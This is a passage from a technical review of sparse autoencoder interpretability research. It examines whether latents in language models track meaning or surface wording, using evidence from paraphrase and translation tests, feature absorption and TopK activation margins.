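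Changing the language caused more misses than rewording the English. At layer 53, the latents missed Serbian sentences about four times as often as English paraphrases. They missed 34.6% of the Serbian sentences in Cyrillic and 25.6% of the same sentences in Latin script. Rewording the Serbian changed the miss rates by only one to three percentage points, so language and alphabet mattered much more than word choice. Karne suggests that the latents work best on the kinds of text that were most common in the model's training data. English is the main language of 40% to 45% of web pages in a large public crawl, while Serbian accounts for less than 0.3%.

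Not every miss is a failure of the latent. Karne lists one latent labeled "mice" that turned off on the Cyrillic version of a sentence about diabetic mice, which looks like a real loss. Another, labeled "emergency preparedness", turned off on a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands. It is stranger that this latent was active on the English and Russian versions than that it turned off.

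### How selection lowers the miss rates

The English miss rates are probably lower than they would be for latents in general, because each latent was selected for the pool using a Russian translation of the English paraphrase in the test.

The overlap figures from the same study give a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose 100 latents are active on an English original. At most about 56 of them are also active on the Russian paraphrase. The average miss rate over the four layers is 10%, so about six of these 56 would turn off on the English paraphrase. But an overlap of 0.63 implies that at least 23 of the original 100 turn off. About 17 of those must therefore be among the other 44 latents, a miss rate of nearly 40%.

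This estimate could easily be off by several points, because it combines averages from different layers and applies the miss rate of content latents to all 56. It also doesn't measure fragility. Some of the 44 latents will have encoded English words that the paraphrase removed, so they should have turned off. Others may have encoded meaning, but only in certain phrasings. The overlap figures can't separate these two groups, so the miss rate for meaning latents in general remains unknown.

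Selection may also explain part of the improvement with depth. Karne interprets the fall from 14.8% to 7.3% as a sign that content latents become more reliable within English in later layers. But the overlap between English originals and Russian paraphrases declines in those layers, so the entry test becomes harder to pass. The latents that pass at layer 53 may therefore be more robust than those that pass at layer 16, even if latents in general are no more reliable there. The overlap between English paraphrases stays roughly level, which fits this explanation. The trend is also less smooth in the smaller models. At four successive depths, the miss rates are 15.5%, 11.7%, 8.5% and 10.0% in the 12B model and 9.0%, 15.2%, 7.1% and 5.9% in the 1B model.

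Passing the Russian test is also weaker evidence than Karne suggests that a latent tracks meaning and not a surface property. Karne considers it strong evidence because the two texts differ in alphabet, language and wording. But 78% of the latent–sentence pairs that passed at layer 16, and 52% at layer 53, came from latents whose labels did not describe content. A likely reason is that Karne read the latents at the end of each sentence, which is usually a full stop. A latent for the end of a sentence would be active in both languages and so pass easily.

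These other latents were also more stable than the content latents at layer 16. The whole pool missed 14.4% of the Serbian sentences in Latin script and the content latents missed 20.8%, which implies that the rest missed about 13%. Latents that, according to their labels, have little to do with meaning are therefore often stable across languages and wordings.

### New texts that resemble a latent's examples

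*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* reports higher average scores than the paraphrase studies, but it uses a different test. The researchers gave GPT-4.1-mini a latent's activating examples and asked for ten new texts with the traits those examples share. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. They didn't give the model a label for the latent, so a bad label couldn't lower the score.

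The new texts are not paraphrases. In one illustration, the texts for a latent about watermelons include a list of sorbet ingredients and a report of an eating competition. Their meanings differ, but they all contain the word "watermelon". A latent for that token alone and a latent for the fruit would both get perfect scores. High sensitivity therefore shows that a latent responds reliably to a type of text, but not whether meaning or wording defines that type.

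A low score could mean that the language model had written unsuitable texts, so the researchers showed raters several of a latent's real examples and one further text, without telling them where that text came from. The raters judged 79% of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the latent to be indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of 24 real activating texts. They rated only one of the failing texts as unrelated, and they never rated a text written for another latent as a close match. Most failures therefore did not come from obviously bad texts, though 24 real texts are too few to rule out a modest difference in quality. Some latents may also have a narrower trigger than the raters could see.

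The main analysis used an autoencoder with about a million latents, trained on the middle of Gemma 2 2B. The researchers sampled 10,000 latents, and 2,061 passed their filters. Of those, 1,347 had labels that predicted their activations well. Most of these 1,347 had high sensitivity, but 82 (6%) scored 0.5 or less and 23 (2%) scored 0.2 or less. Each score comes from only ten texts, so chance explains some of the 82. A latent that activates on 80% of suitable texts would score 0.5 or less about 3% of the time. It would almost never score 0.2 or less, so the 23 are much harder to explain by chance.

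A good label doesn't guarantee that a latent will respond to new examples of what the label describes. The correlation between sensitivity and how well the label predicted activations was only 0.24. Eight latents with good labels did not activate on any of the new texts. Three of these may have failed to activate because the generated texts began with the trigger word and gave the latent no context.

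Average sensitivity also fell as autoencoders became wider, from 0.92 to 0.94 with about 65,000 latents to between 0.85 and 0.87 with a million. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for how often latents are active, and it appeared in all seven types of autoencoder they tested. Sensitivity rose slightly when more latents were active at once, whereas Huang and colleagues found that retention of rare latents under paraphrase fell from 0.645 to 0.497 as the number of latents allowed to be active at once rose from 32 to 128.

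As in Karne's study, selecting latents raised the scores. In a set of 112 smaller autoencoders, excluding latents that often failed on their own shortened examples raised average sensitivity from 0.83 to 0.98. Some of the excluded latents probably needed more context, so 0.83 isn't a fair estimate either. But someone who picks a latent from a public directory hasn't applied this filter and shouldn't expect a score of 0.98.

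### How unevenly the losses fall

A reworded text can keep most of its active latents while losing many of the informative ones. Huang and colleagues found that common latents, which are active on at least half of all activation vectors, stayed active on 96% to nearly 100% of paraphrases. In the same autoencoders, rare latents stayed active on only 59% to 65%. Suppose a text has eight common latents, retained at a rate of 98%, and 12 rare ones, retained at 60%. Overall retention is then 75%, close to the upper limit for English paraphrases in Karne's later study. But more than half of the retained latents are common ones, which carry little information about the text because they are active on so many others.

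Small losses also add up when an explanation depends on several latents. If each of five latents has a 90% chance of staying active and they fail independently, all five will stay active on only 59% of paraphrases. If they tend to fail on the same paraphrases, the figure could be as high as 90%. The average miss rates don't show which case applies, so anyone using a group of latents would need to test them together.

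## How can a latent for wording be told from a latent for meaning?

Whether a latent passes a paraphrase test depends on what it is claimed to represent. A latent labeled "the word 'wait'" should turn off when a paraphrase drops that word, but one labeled "reconsidering a plan" should stay active. Both labels may fit the examples that activate a latent most strongly, because "wait" often signals reconsideration in text written by people and language models. To find out which label is right, researchers need texts that contain either the word or the reconsideration, but not both.

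### A two-by-two test

*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026) gives two sentences that separate a latent for the word "wait" from a latent for a change of plan. "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" contains only the change of plan, and "Please wait by the entrance" contains only the word. Adding a sentence with both and one with neither gives four cases.

| | The plan changes | No change of plan |
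|---|---|---|
| Contains "wait" | "Wait, the route is blocked; let's try another" | "Please wait by the entrance" |
| Doesn't contain "wait" | "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" | "The museum opens at nine" |

The next table gives invented activations for five latents. The effect of meaning is the average change in activation when the plan changes and the presence of "wait" stays the same. The effect of wording is the average change when "wait" is added and the plan stays the same.

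| Latent | Both | Meaning only | Word only | Neither | Effect of meaning | Effect of wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the word "wait" | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| reconsidering | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| mixed, responds to either | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| mixed, needs both | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| always on | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

If we compared only "both" with "neither", the first four latents would look identical. A paraphrase test compares "both" with "meaning only", so the always-on latent passes it, and the latent that needs both properties looks like one for the word "wait". On "Please wait by the entrance", that latent stays off, as a latent for reconsidering would. Meaning and wording have equal effects on each of the two mixed latents, but these latents would cause an auditor different problems. The one that responds to either property gives false alarms when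 someone is asked to wait, and the one that needs both misses changes of plan expressed without the word "wait".

One sentence per case isn't enough, because a latent for the word "blocked" would look like a perfect latent for reconsidering if it were active on both sentences in which the plan changes and on neither of the others. Researchers need many sets of sentences that describe different changes of plan. Even then, the test rules out only the words that researchers thought to control for.

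### Latents that seem to represent reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some latents are much more active on this text than on other text. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, interpret a set of such latents as representing reasoning. Amplifying these latents raised scores on reasoning benchmarks by 2.2% and made the written reasoning 20.5% longer. They also found evidence that the latents exist only in models with reasoning abilities.

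In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues argue that latents like these may follow the vocabulary of reasoning instead. They require a genuine reasoning latent to meet three criteria:

- **Reasoning specificity:** it is reliably active on text that involves reasoning and much less active on other text.
- **Non-spurious correlation:** it isn't active on other text just because that text contains phrases such as "therefore" or "let us consider".
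- **Semantic invariance:** it stays stable when a paraphrase changes the vocabulary, tone or presentation but keeps the reasoning.

In the two-by-two test, the first criterion compares "both" with "neither", the second concerns "word only", and the third concerns "meaning only".

Ma and colleagues used the first criterion to choose candidates. They took 1,000 excerpts of written reasoning and 1,000 of general text, each at most 64 tokens, and recorded every latent's highest activation in each excerpt. They then ranked the latents by Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two average activations divided by their pooled standard deviation, and kept the top 100. They did this for 22 combinations of model, layer, reasoning dataset and ranking method.

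Even before further tests, the small overlap between the two reasoning datasets' top latents suggested that many of these latents don't track reasoning in general. One dataset contained competition mathematics and the other general questions. In six layers of two Gemma 3 models, their top 100 lists shared only 11 to 32 latents. Latents for reasoning in general should have appeared on both lists.

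### Why sparsity might favor cue words

Ma and colleagues also proved a theorem that suggests why an autoencoder might learn the vocabulary of reasoning more easily than reasoning itself. They assume that reasoning text has a stable cue, such as the word "wait", and content that varies from text to text. The activation vector is then

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g,$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of the cue and *g* is a random mixture of *k* − 1 other directions, $v_2, \dots, v_k$. All *k* directions have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. Each coordinate of *g* is an independent normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1/(*k* − 1), so the average squared length of the content is $b^2$ no matter how many directions it covers.

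The code *z* minimises

$$\lVert h - Wz\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1,$$

where the columns of *W* are the *k* directions. This dictionary could reproduce *h* perfectly, so any loss comes from the L1 penalty. Because the directions are perpendicular, we can solve for each coordinate separately. The penalty moves every coordinate towards zero by λ/2, and coordinates smaller than λ/2 become exactly zero. The cue keeps $a - \lambda/2$, if *a* is larger than λ/2. For the content, the theorem gives

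$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=2}^{k} z_i^2\Big] \le b^2\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}.$$

Spreading the same amount of content over more directions makes each coordinate smaller, until the penalty removes nearly all of them. Suppose *a* and *b* are both 1 and λ is 0.2. The cue's coordinate falls only from 1 to 0.9, but the content keeps just 15% of its squared length if it covers 100 directions, 1.2% if it covers 400 and 0.04% if it covers 900, according to the exact formula in the proof. TopK has a similar problem, because with *K* active latents the share of the content that survives is at most roughly proportional to *K* log *k*/*k*.

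The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that *g* averages to zero, which means the varying content has no direction in common. If all texts about reconsidering a plan shared a direction, that direction would be as stable as the cue, and the code would keep it just as easily. The theorem is therefore about stable and variable properties, which need not correspond to wording and meaning. Ma and colleagues describe it as motivation for their experiments, not as a full account of how autoencoders train.

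### Token concentration

A simple way to look for dependence on particular words is to add up a latent's activation on each token in a body of text. Let $p_t$ be token *t*'s share of the total. Ma and colleagues define token concentration as the combined share of the 30 tokens with the highest average activation. They also measure normalised entropy, which is usually defined as

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log V}\sum_t p_t \log p_t,$$

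where *V* is the number of different tokens. It is 0 if all the activation is on one token and 1 if the activation is spread evenly.

Neither measure alone can distinguish form latents from meaning latents. Suppose a text collection has 1,000 different tokens. A latent active only on "wait" has a concentration of 1 and an entropy of 0. A latent equally active on 30 words for politicians also has a concentration of 1, and its entropy is 0.49, but it may well represent meaning. A latent for the passive voice represents form, yet it could be active on hundreds of verbs and have a low concentration.

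The measures are more useful for comparing layers. In Gemma-3-4B, concentration was lower and entropy higher in the middle layers than near the input or the output. Ma and colleagues therefore focused on middle and later layers, where they thought latents for reasoning were most likely. Even there, the candidates' average concentration ranged from 0.40 to 0.71 across models, layers and datasets.

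### Inserting the words without the reasoning

Ma and colleagues then tested the "word only" case. For each candidate latent, they found the tokens and short phrases that activated it most and inserted a few into general text. They tried eight ways of inserting them, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them through the text or adding a three-token phrase. They compared 500 altered texts with 500 unaltered ones and classified each latent by the method that had the largest effect on it.

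In the 14 main combinations, 45% to 90% of the candidates became at least slightly more active (Cohen's *d* of 0.2 or more), and 23% to 66% became much more active (*d* of 0.8 or more). The effects were weaker in two older Gemma 2 models, where 43% to 56% of candidates reached the lower threshold and no more than 8% reached the higher one.

The mean can overstate how much of the difference the inserted tokens explain. At layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B, the candidates' mean activation was 417 on general text, 550 after the insertion and 558 on reasoning text, so the insertion closed almost the whole gap. The median activations were 26, 69 and 144, a gap that the insertion closed by only about a third. Strong responses in a minority of cases probably raised the mean.

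A control that inserted other tokens would also have helped. At that layer, inserting tokens at the start of the text was the most effective method for about 70% of the candidates. Mei and Ma found that adding almost anything in front of a sentence changes many of its active latents, so some of the response may not have depended on which tokens were added.

Inserting a word also can't distinguish a latent for that word from a mixed latent that responds to either the word or the reasoning, because both become more active when the word appears.

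### Searching for counterexamples

The remaining candidates didn't respond measurably to inserted tokens, so they might have represented reasoning. Ma and colleagues examined up to 20 of them per combination, 248 in total, and used Gemini 3 Pro to look for counterexamples. They showed Gemini the tokens and passages that activated a latent most strongly, and it proposed a pattern that might explain them. In each round, it wrote five texts that fit the pattern but involved no reasoning. It also wrote five paraphrases meant to keep the reasoning in strongly activating passages.

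A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it activated the latent at more than half of the latent's highest activation on reasoning text. A paraphrase counted as one if it activated the latent at less than 5% of that maximum. The search stopped when it had found three counterexamples of each kind, or after ten rounds. Gemini then judged from all the evidence whether the latent was a genuine reasoning latent.

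None of the 248 latents passed, nor did any of another 117 in Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 models. Ma and colleagues report how many rounds the search took for 153 latents, and it took only one or two for three-quarters of them.

Some of the counterexamples are convincing. Two latents, for example, look like latents for particular ways of writing. One was active on the "I" in "First, I need to". It responded just as strongly when the speaker needed to wipe a table as when planning a calculation, but it didn't respond when a paraphrase of the calculation began "Start by noting the 7 marbles Olivia has originally". The other was active on formal words for organising a task, such as "break down". It was also active on text about a software update that sorted a settings menu, but not on a paraphrase that used "split the big task into smaller bits".

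Other counterexamples are weaker because the supposedly non-reasoning text seems to involve reasoning. In one, someone works out which board belongs at the bottom of a bookshelf by looking for drilled holes. In another, someone checks whether a car's tires need air by finding the recommended pressure. A latent for solving problems should be active on both texts.

Some of the paraphrases have the opposite fault and lose part of the original meaning. One original passage describes a plan for answering a question about the ethics of AI, starting with the data used for training. Its paraphrase states only that ethical risks are greatest during data collection. This keeps the topic but drops the plan, so a latent for planning should turn off. Ma and colleagues don't report that any person checked the paraphrases.

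These faults matter because a latent that doesn't represent reasoning may still represent some other meaning, rather than wording. Several latents in the paper's appendix seem to respond when a speaker states an intention in the first person. Such a latent doesn't represent reasoning, but it might pass a fair test of whether it represents stated intentions.

### Would a known meaning latent pass?

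Searching for any paraphrase on which a latent fails is a much stricter test than averaging over ordinary paraphrases. Suppose a latent stays active on 90% of ordinary paraphrases, which is about what Karne found within English for latents with content labels. If failures are independent, 50 random paraphrases (the most that ten rounds can produce) have an 89% chance of including at least three failures. Even a latent that stays active on 95% has a 46% chance of failing at least three times.

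But random failures can't explain how quickly most of the searches ended. For the latent that stays active on 90% of paraphrases, the chance of at least three failures in two rounds (ten paraphrases) is only 7%. Gemini knew which tokens activated each latent, so it could avoid them deliberately. Its success is good evidence that many of the latents depend on those tokens or on phrases that contain them. The search doesn't measure how often the latents would fail if someone reworded a passage without trying to turn them off. A latent could score highly in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, where the new texts are meant to activate it, and still fail this search.

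The paper has no control to show whether a latent that really tracks meaning can pass the test. Ma and colleagues could have run the same search on a latent for politicians that had already passed tests with human-checked paraphrases and translations. If Gemini had also found three faithful paraphrases that turned off that latent and three texts without politicians that activated it, the result of 0 out of 248 would be weak evidence about reasoning, but it would be much stronger evidence if the politicians latent had passed. Without this comparison, we can't tell how much of the result is due to the latents and how much to the strictness of the test.

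The choice of candidates may also have excluded some of the most promising latents. A latent for reconsidering a plan should be active only on the few excerpts where someone reconsiders one. If its activation were 1 on 5% of the reasoning excerpts and 0 on everything else, its Cohen's *d* would be about 0.32. The top 100 latents averaged between 0.68 and 1.04 in the main combinations, so this one would probably not make the list. Cutting the texts to 64 tokens makes the problem worse if it keeps mainly the start of each piece of reasoning, where a writer is more likely to announce a plan than to reconsider one. This may be why so many candidates respond to phrases like "First, I need to".

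Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single latents chosen by comparing reasoning text with other text. They don't rule out that some latents respond partly to cue words and partly to reasoning, or that information about reasoning is spread over many latents, in which case a group of latents might pass even though no single one would.

### What steering can show

The results of Galichin and colleagues don't contradict this conclusion. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, points out that steering experiments and attempts to falsify reasoning latents test different propositions. A latent can affect reasoning without representing it. For example, if amplifying a latent makes the model write "wait", the model may then reconsider its answer because reconsideration usually follows that word. A latent for the vocabulary of reasoning might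 well appear only in models that use this vocabulary often.

Selecting latents by their effect on words can be useful. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) describes a method that keeps only the latents that raise the model's scores for keywords associated with a reasoning strategy, which removes more than 99% of them. It then ranks the rest by how well they control the strategy. Steering with the chosen latents moved models from wrong lines of reasoning to correct ones and raised accuracy by 7 percentage points.

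Ma and colleagues also tried steering, but their experiment was too small to show much. They amplified three latents in one layer of Gemma-3-12B, one at a time. Accuracy on a 30-problem mathematics test went from 26.7% to 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7%. On a set of science questions, it fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. They used only one strength, adding twice each latent's highest recorded activation at every step. The large drops may show only that steering at this strength disrupts the model.

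### Testing all four cases with fixed passages

Wang and colleagues ran a version of the two-by-two test that doesn't keep searching until a latent fails. They tested five kinds of reasoning, including planning and backtracking (revising an earlier choice after meeting an obstacle). For each kind, a language model wrote 500 passages, 400 for choosing a latent and 100 for testing it. The model then wrote two versions of each test passage. One kept the kind of reasoning but removed its typical words, and the other kept some of those words but removed the reasoning.

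They fixed the latent and its activation cutoff before writing the new versions, choosing a cutoff at which the latent was active on at most 5% of a set of unrelated documents. After they removed the typical words, the backtracking latents from two ordinary kinds of autoencoder detected fewer than 5% of the passages. This detection rate was no higher than the false positive rate the cutoff allowed on unrelated text.

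A latent from Mean-Chunk, an autoencoder trained on the average activation vector of a whole passage instead of the vectors of single tokens, detected 66% of the rewritten passages. This suggests that a single latent can respond to backtracking across many wordings. But a latent that misses a third of the rewritten passages would almost certainly fail Ma and colleagues' search, which needs only three failing paraphrases.

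The comparison between the autoencoders was not entirely even. From one set of passages, Wang and colleagues removed the words that most strongly activated the ordinary autoencoders' latents, and they kept such words in the other set. They didn't do the same for the words that activated the Mean-Chunk latents. They defend this choice by arguing that people searching for examples of reasoning often need to find passages without obvious cue words.

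Their overall score is the average of the share of passages detected when only the reasoning remains and the share correctly ignored when only the words remain. A latent that was never active would score 50%, because it would miss every passage of the first kind and correctly ignore every passage of the second. A latent that was always active would also score 50%, so that is the baseline. The two ordinary autoencoders scored below it, at 46.6% and 25.9%. Three versions of an autoencoder trained partly to predict neighboring passages scored between 59% and 64%, which is better than the baseline but far from perfect.

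### Sorting latents by language or label

The two-by-two test needs new passages for every claim, so running it on thousands of latents takes a lot of work. It takes less work to check whether a latent is active on both a sentence and its translation. The sentence serves as the test's "both" case and the translation as "meaning only", and an unrelated sentence can serve as "neither".

One of Karne's examples shows why translation is informative. A latent labelled "border" was active on an English sentence about a bridge linking a city in Brazil with one in French Guiana, and on its Russian translation. The English sentence doesn't contain the word "border", so the latent seems to respond to something closer to the idea. But some latents for form, such as those for the end of a sentence, can also be active on both a sentence and its translation. The method also doesn't test text that uses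 the word without the idea, such as a recipe for a cake with a chocolate border, so it can't show whether the "border" latent is active there too.

Having a language model sort the labels takes even less work. Karne did this too, using Claude Sonnet to put each label into one of five categories (content, surface form, a particular language, a mixture, or other) without seeing the texts or activations. But a label such as "border" doesn't show whether it describes a word or an idea.

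The result also depends on which model wrote the labels. The classifier rejected 33% of Claude's labels as not describing content, but 27% of Gemini's labels for nearly the same latents. At layer 53, it rejected 45% of Claude's and 30% of Gemini's. The latents' activations were the same in both cases, so much of the difference must come from how the two models described them.

A classifier can avoid this problem by reading the activating texts directly. Wang and colleagues took 1,000 random latents from each autoencoder and, for each latent, showed a language model ten texts from different documents that strongly activated it. A latent counted as high-level if at least six of the texts shared a topic or function and no simple rule about their surface features could explain the pattern. In an ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder, 17.2% of latents qualified, compared with 34.8% in the Mean-Chunk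 autoencoder.

The two classifiers are likely to disagree about a latent labeled "reconsidering" if "wait" appears in all its strongest examples. The classifier that reads the label will count it as a meaning latent. The one that reads the texts may count it as a form latent, because the word "wait" explains them well enough. Only new texts that contain the word without a change of plan, or a change of plan without the word, can show which is right. An auditor could therefore use either classifier to shortlist latents, then run the two-by-two test on the ones that matter most.

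## Why do latents for meaning drop out under paraphrase, and can training prevent it?

A latent for politicians may turn off when someone rewords a sentence, even though the sentence still mentions a politician. This has four possible causes, and changing the autoencoder's training can help with only two of them.

| Cause | How to check | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| The language model's own activation changed | See whether a linear probe for the concept also fails on the paraphrase | Nothing done to the autoencoder |
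| The latent's score fell just below the cutoff | Compare the score with the cutoff on both texts | Training that keeps the latent selected, or reading the score directly |
| A more specific latent took over | Look for a newly active latent that adds the same concept to the reconstruction | Training that keeps general latents active |
| The measurement created the loss | Repeat the test on single tokens and on uncut texts | A better measurement |

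A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the language model's activation vectors. If a probe for politicians still works on the paraphrase, the vectors probably still contain the information and the autoencoder has failed to show it.

Probe results can be hard to interpret, because a model can represent a feature weakly. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied latents that respond to a word's first letter. These latents missed 327 Indonesian verbs that a probe classified correctly, and another latent had taken over in only seven cases. Zhang and colleagues attribute the other misses to the model encoding these verbs' first letters weakly. Researchers should therefore check whether the probe's confidence has dropped, as well as whether its classification is still correct.

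### When a more specific latent takes over

A text about algebra is also about math, but an autoencoder with a latent for each may activate only the algebra latent. If the algebra latent also represents math, the autoencoder can leave the math latent off and use one fewer latent. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this "feature absorption" in *A is for Absorption*.

Suppose the model represents math and algebra with perpendicular directions *m* and *a*, each of length 1. A text about algebra then has the activation vector *m* + *a*. Let the math latent have an activation of 1 − δ on this text, and let the algebra latent have an activation of 1 and the decoder vector *a* + δ*m*. The reconstruction is

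$$(1-\delta)\,m + (a+\delta m) = m + a,$$

which is perfect for any δ from 0 to 1. The total activation is 2 − δ, so an L1 penalty pushes δ towards 1, where the math latent is off. (If decoder vectors must have length 1, the total is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which also falls, from 2 to about 1.41.) On texts about other kinds of math, the math latent works normally, so its strongest examples give no hint of the problem.

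Chanin and colleagues saw this happen in a small autoencoder with four latents, trained on artificial data with four features. The autoencoder recovered all four features when they occurred independently, but when one feature occurred only with another, the latent for the more general feature turned off whenever the more specific feature was present.

A paraphrase can trigger absorption by using a more specific word. If "The class used math to find the unknown number" becomes "The class used algebra to find the unknown number", the math latent may turn off. The reconstruction still contains the math direction, but someone monitoring only the math latent would miss the second sentence.

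The best-documented real case involves spelling. In an autoencoder for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, one latent was active on most tokens that start with "s" but not on "short", which had its own latent. The "short" latent's decoder vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a probe for "starts with S". But it activated about five times as strongly as the general latent usually did, so it contributed about as much in the probe's direction. Removing the "short" latent greatly reduced the model's ability to name the first letter, but removing it had no significant effect if Chanin and colleagues had already taken the probe's direction out of it.

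Their test for absorption finds tokens that the probe classifies correctly but the general latent misses, then checks whether one other latent has by far the largest effect on the model's answer. The test doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because attention has by then copied the first-letter information to another position. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes a later version that directly measures how much each latent contributes to the probe's direction.

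Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, with more in wider and sparser ones. But across 36 autoencoders, Zhang and colleagues attributed only 19% of missed tokens to absorption. The share was higher, at 50% to 71%, in TopK autoencoders with at least 16,000 latents and an L0 of 80 or less. They also found that the latent that takes over usually doesn't represent a strict subcategory. For example, a latent for the letters "st" replaced the "s" latent on "stasis" but was also active on "isStatic", which doesn't start with "s". These rates are for first letters in single tokens, so they are weak evidence of how often "algebra" replaces "math" in a paraphrase.

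Matryoshka autoencoders are designed to reduce absorption. During training, the first few latents must reconstruct the activation on their own, and so must each larger group that includes them, up to the full set. An early latent for math therefore has to stay active on algebra texts, even if a later latent represents algebra, because the early group would otherwise reconstruct those texts badly. In a toy model in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a standard autoencoder's general latents turned off when specific features were present, while the Matryoshka version recovered the true features. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the method greatly reduced absorption on Gemma 2 2B, but that some latents remain redundant or hard to interpret.

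Less absorption hasn't yet led to more reliable latents overall. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Matryoshka autoencoders with 65,000 latents had an average sensitivity of 0.78 on Gemma 2 2B before any filtering, the lowest of seven types. Half of their latents often failed to activate even on shortened versions of their own examples, so missing context may explain much of the low sensitivity.

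### The active margin

A latent can also drop out because its score was close to the cutoff. In a TopK autoencoder, an active latent's margin is its score minus the highest score among the latents that were not selected. In this made-up example, the autoencoder selects three latents (*k* = 3).

| Latent | Score on original | Rank | Score on paraphrase | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| voters | 4.00 | 1 | 3.90 | 1 |
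| rallies | 2.50 | 2 | 2.60 | 2 |
| politicians | 1.05 | 3 | 1.02 | 4 |
| greetings | 1.00 | 4 | 1.04 | 3 |
| cities | 0.20 | 5 | 0.25 | 5 |

The politicians latent has a margin of 0.05 on the original. The paraphrase lowers its score by 0.03 and raises the greetings latent's score by 0.04. This combined shift of 0.07 exceeds the margin, so the two latents swap ranks and the activation of the politicians latent falls from 1.05 to 0.

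In general, if $m_i$ is the margin on the original and $\eta_i$ is the change in the margin, the latent drops out when

$$m_i + \eta_i < 0.$$

The definition of the margin depends on the type of autoencoder. For a JumpReLU, it is the score minus the latent's threshold, and for a ReLU, it is the score itself. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) adds a condition for TopK. If the highest unselected score is negative, the margin is the distance to zero, because the ReLU turns off any latent with a negative score even if it ranks in the top *k*.

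A latent can drop out of the top *k* even if its own score doesn't change. Zhang and colleagues give an example with *k* = 2 and three latents whose scores are 1, *x* + 2 and 2 − *x*. The first latent is active when *x* is −2 or 2, because one of the others then scores 0. When *x* is 0, both of the others score 2, and the first latent turns off. Zhang and colleagues call this rank interference and note that it can also be useful because it turns off some latents that should not be active.

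Many latents fall near the cutoff in public autoencoders too. When Li set one active latent to zero in TopK autoencoders for three small Pythia models, the set of active latents one layer later changed in 74% to 89% of cases. Latents that entered or left this set accounted for most of the change in the activations, compared with only 5% in a comparable ReLU autoencoder. The change represented by these latents was a median of 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the real change in the model's activation vector. A change in the active set can therefore make a small change in the model look large. Li didn't test paraphrases, but they could have the same effect.

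### What happens when the active budget grows

Huang and colleagues used the margin to explain why rare latents drop out under paraphrase. They trained TopK autoencoders on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. They first increased both the width, from 3,072 to 12,288, and the number of active latents (*k*), from 32 to 128, and the retention rate of rare latents fell from 0.650 to 0.585.

To separate the two factors, they then trained autoencoders with every combination of three widths and three active budgets, using three seeds for each. The table gives the average retention of rare latents at each setting.

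| Factor | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active budget (32, 64, 128) | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Width (3,072, 6,144, 12,288) | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

Retention fell by 14.8 points as *k* rose but hardly changed with width. Reconstruction improved as *k* rose, so choosing *k* by reconstruction error alone would give less reliable latents on average.

Huang and colleagues attribute the fall to scores crowding around the cutoff. They call a text near-cutoff if its scores ranked *k* and *k* + 1 differ by less than 0.01. The share of such texts rose from 10% to 27% to 54% as *k* increased.

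But average retention might fall for a simpler reason: a larger budget admits weaker latents, which are easier to lose. A latent ranked 100th, for example, counts when *k* is 128 but not when *k* is 32. The average can therefore fall even if no latent has become less reliable. Huang and colleagues' data fit this explanation. With *k* at 128, the quarter of selected latents with the largest margins, about 32 per text, stayed selected about 96% of the time. That figure includes common latents, so it isn't directly comparable with the retention rates above. A fairer test would follow the 32 highest-scoring latents on each text at every value of *k*.

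### How well the margin predicts losses

Huang and colleagues divided the selected latents into eight equal groups by margin. The share that dropped out fell steadily, from 94.1% in the group nearest the cutoff to 0.6% in the group farthest from it.

They also report an AUROC for each layer. This is the probability that a randomly chosen latent that dropped out had a smaller margin than a randomly chosen one that stayed. Guessing would give 0.5.

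The margin predicts losses at every layer reported. Its AUROC was 0.85 at layer 4 of GPT-2, 0.84 at layer 6, 0.80 at layer 7, and between 0.75 and 0.77 at layers 9 to 11. It was lowest at layer 8, the main layer studied, but that value, 0.728, comes from a single training run.

The 94.1% is probably too high, because the eight groups seem to include latents that were never active. They contain 37,756 cases, almost exactly 295 paraphrase pairs times 128 selected latents. Their average rank is 64.5, the average of the numbers from 1 to 128. The groups therefore seem to cover every selected latent, including those near the cutoff with scores of zero or less. A latent that was already off on the original can't be lost in the paraphrase.

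The AUROC for layer 8 supports the same conclusion. The drop rates in the eight groups imply an AUROC of about 0.90, well above the reported 0.728, so the drop rates and the reported AUROC can't describe the same cases.

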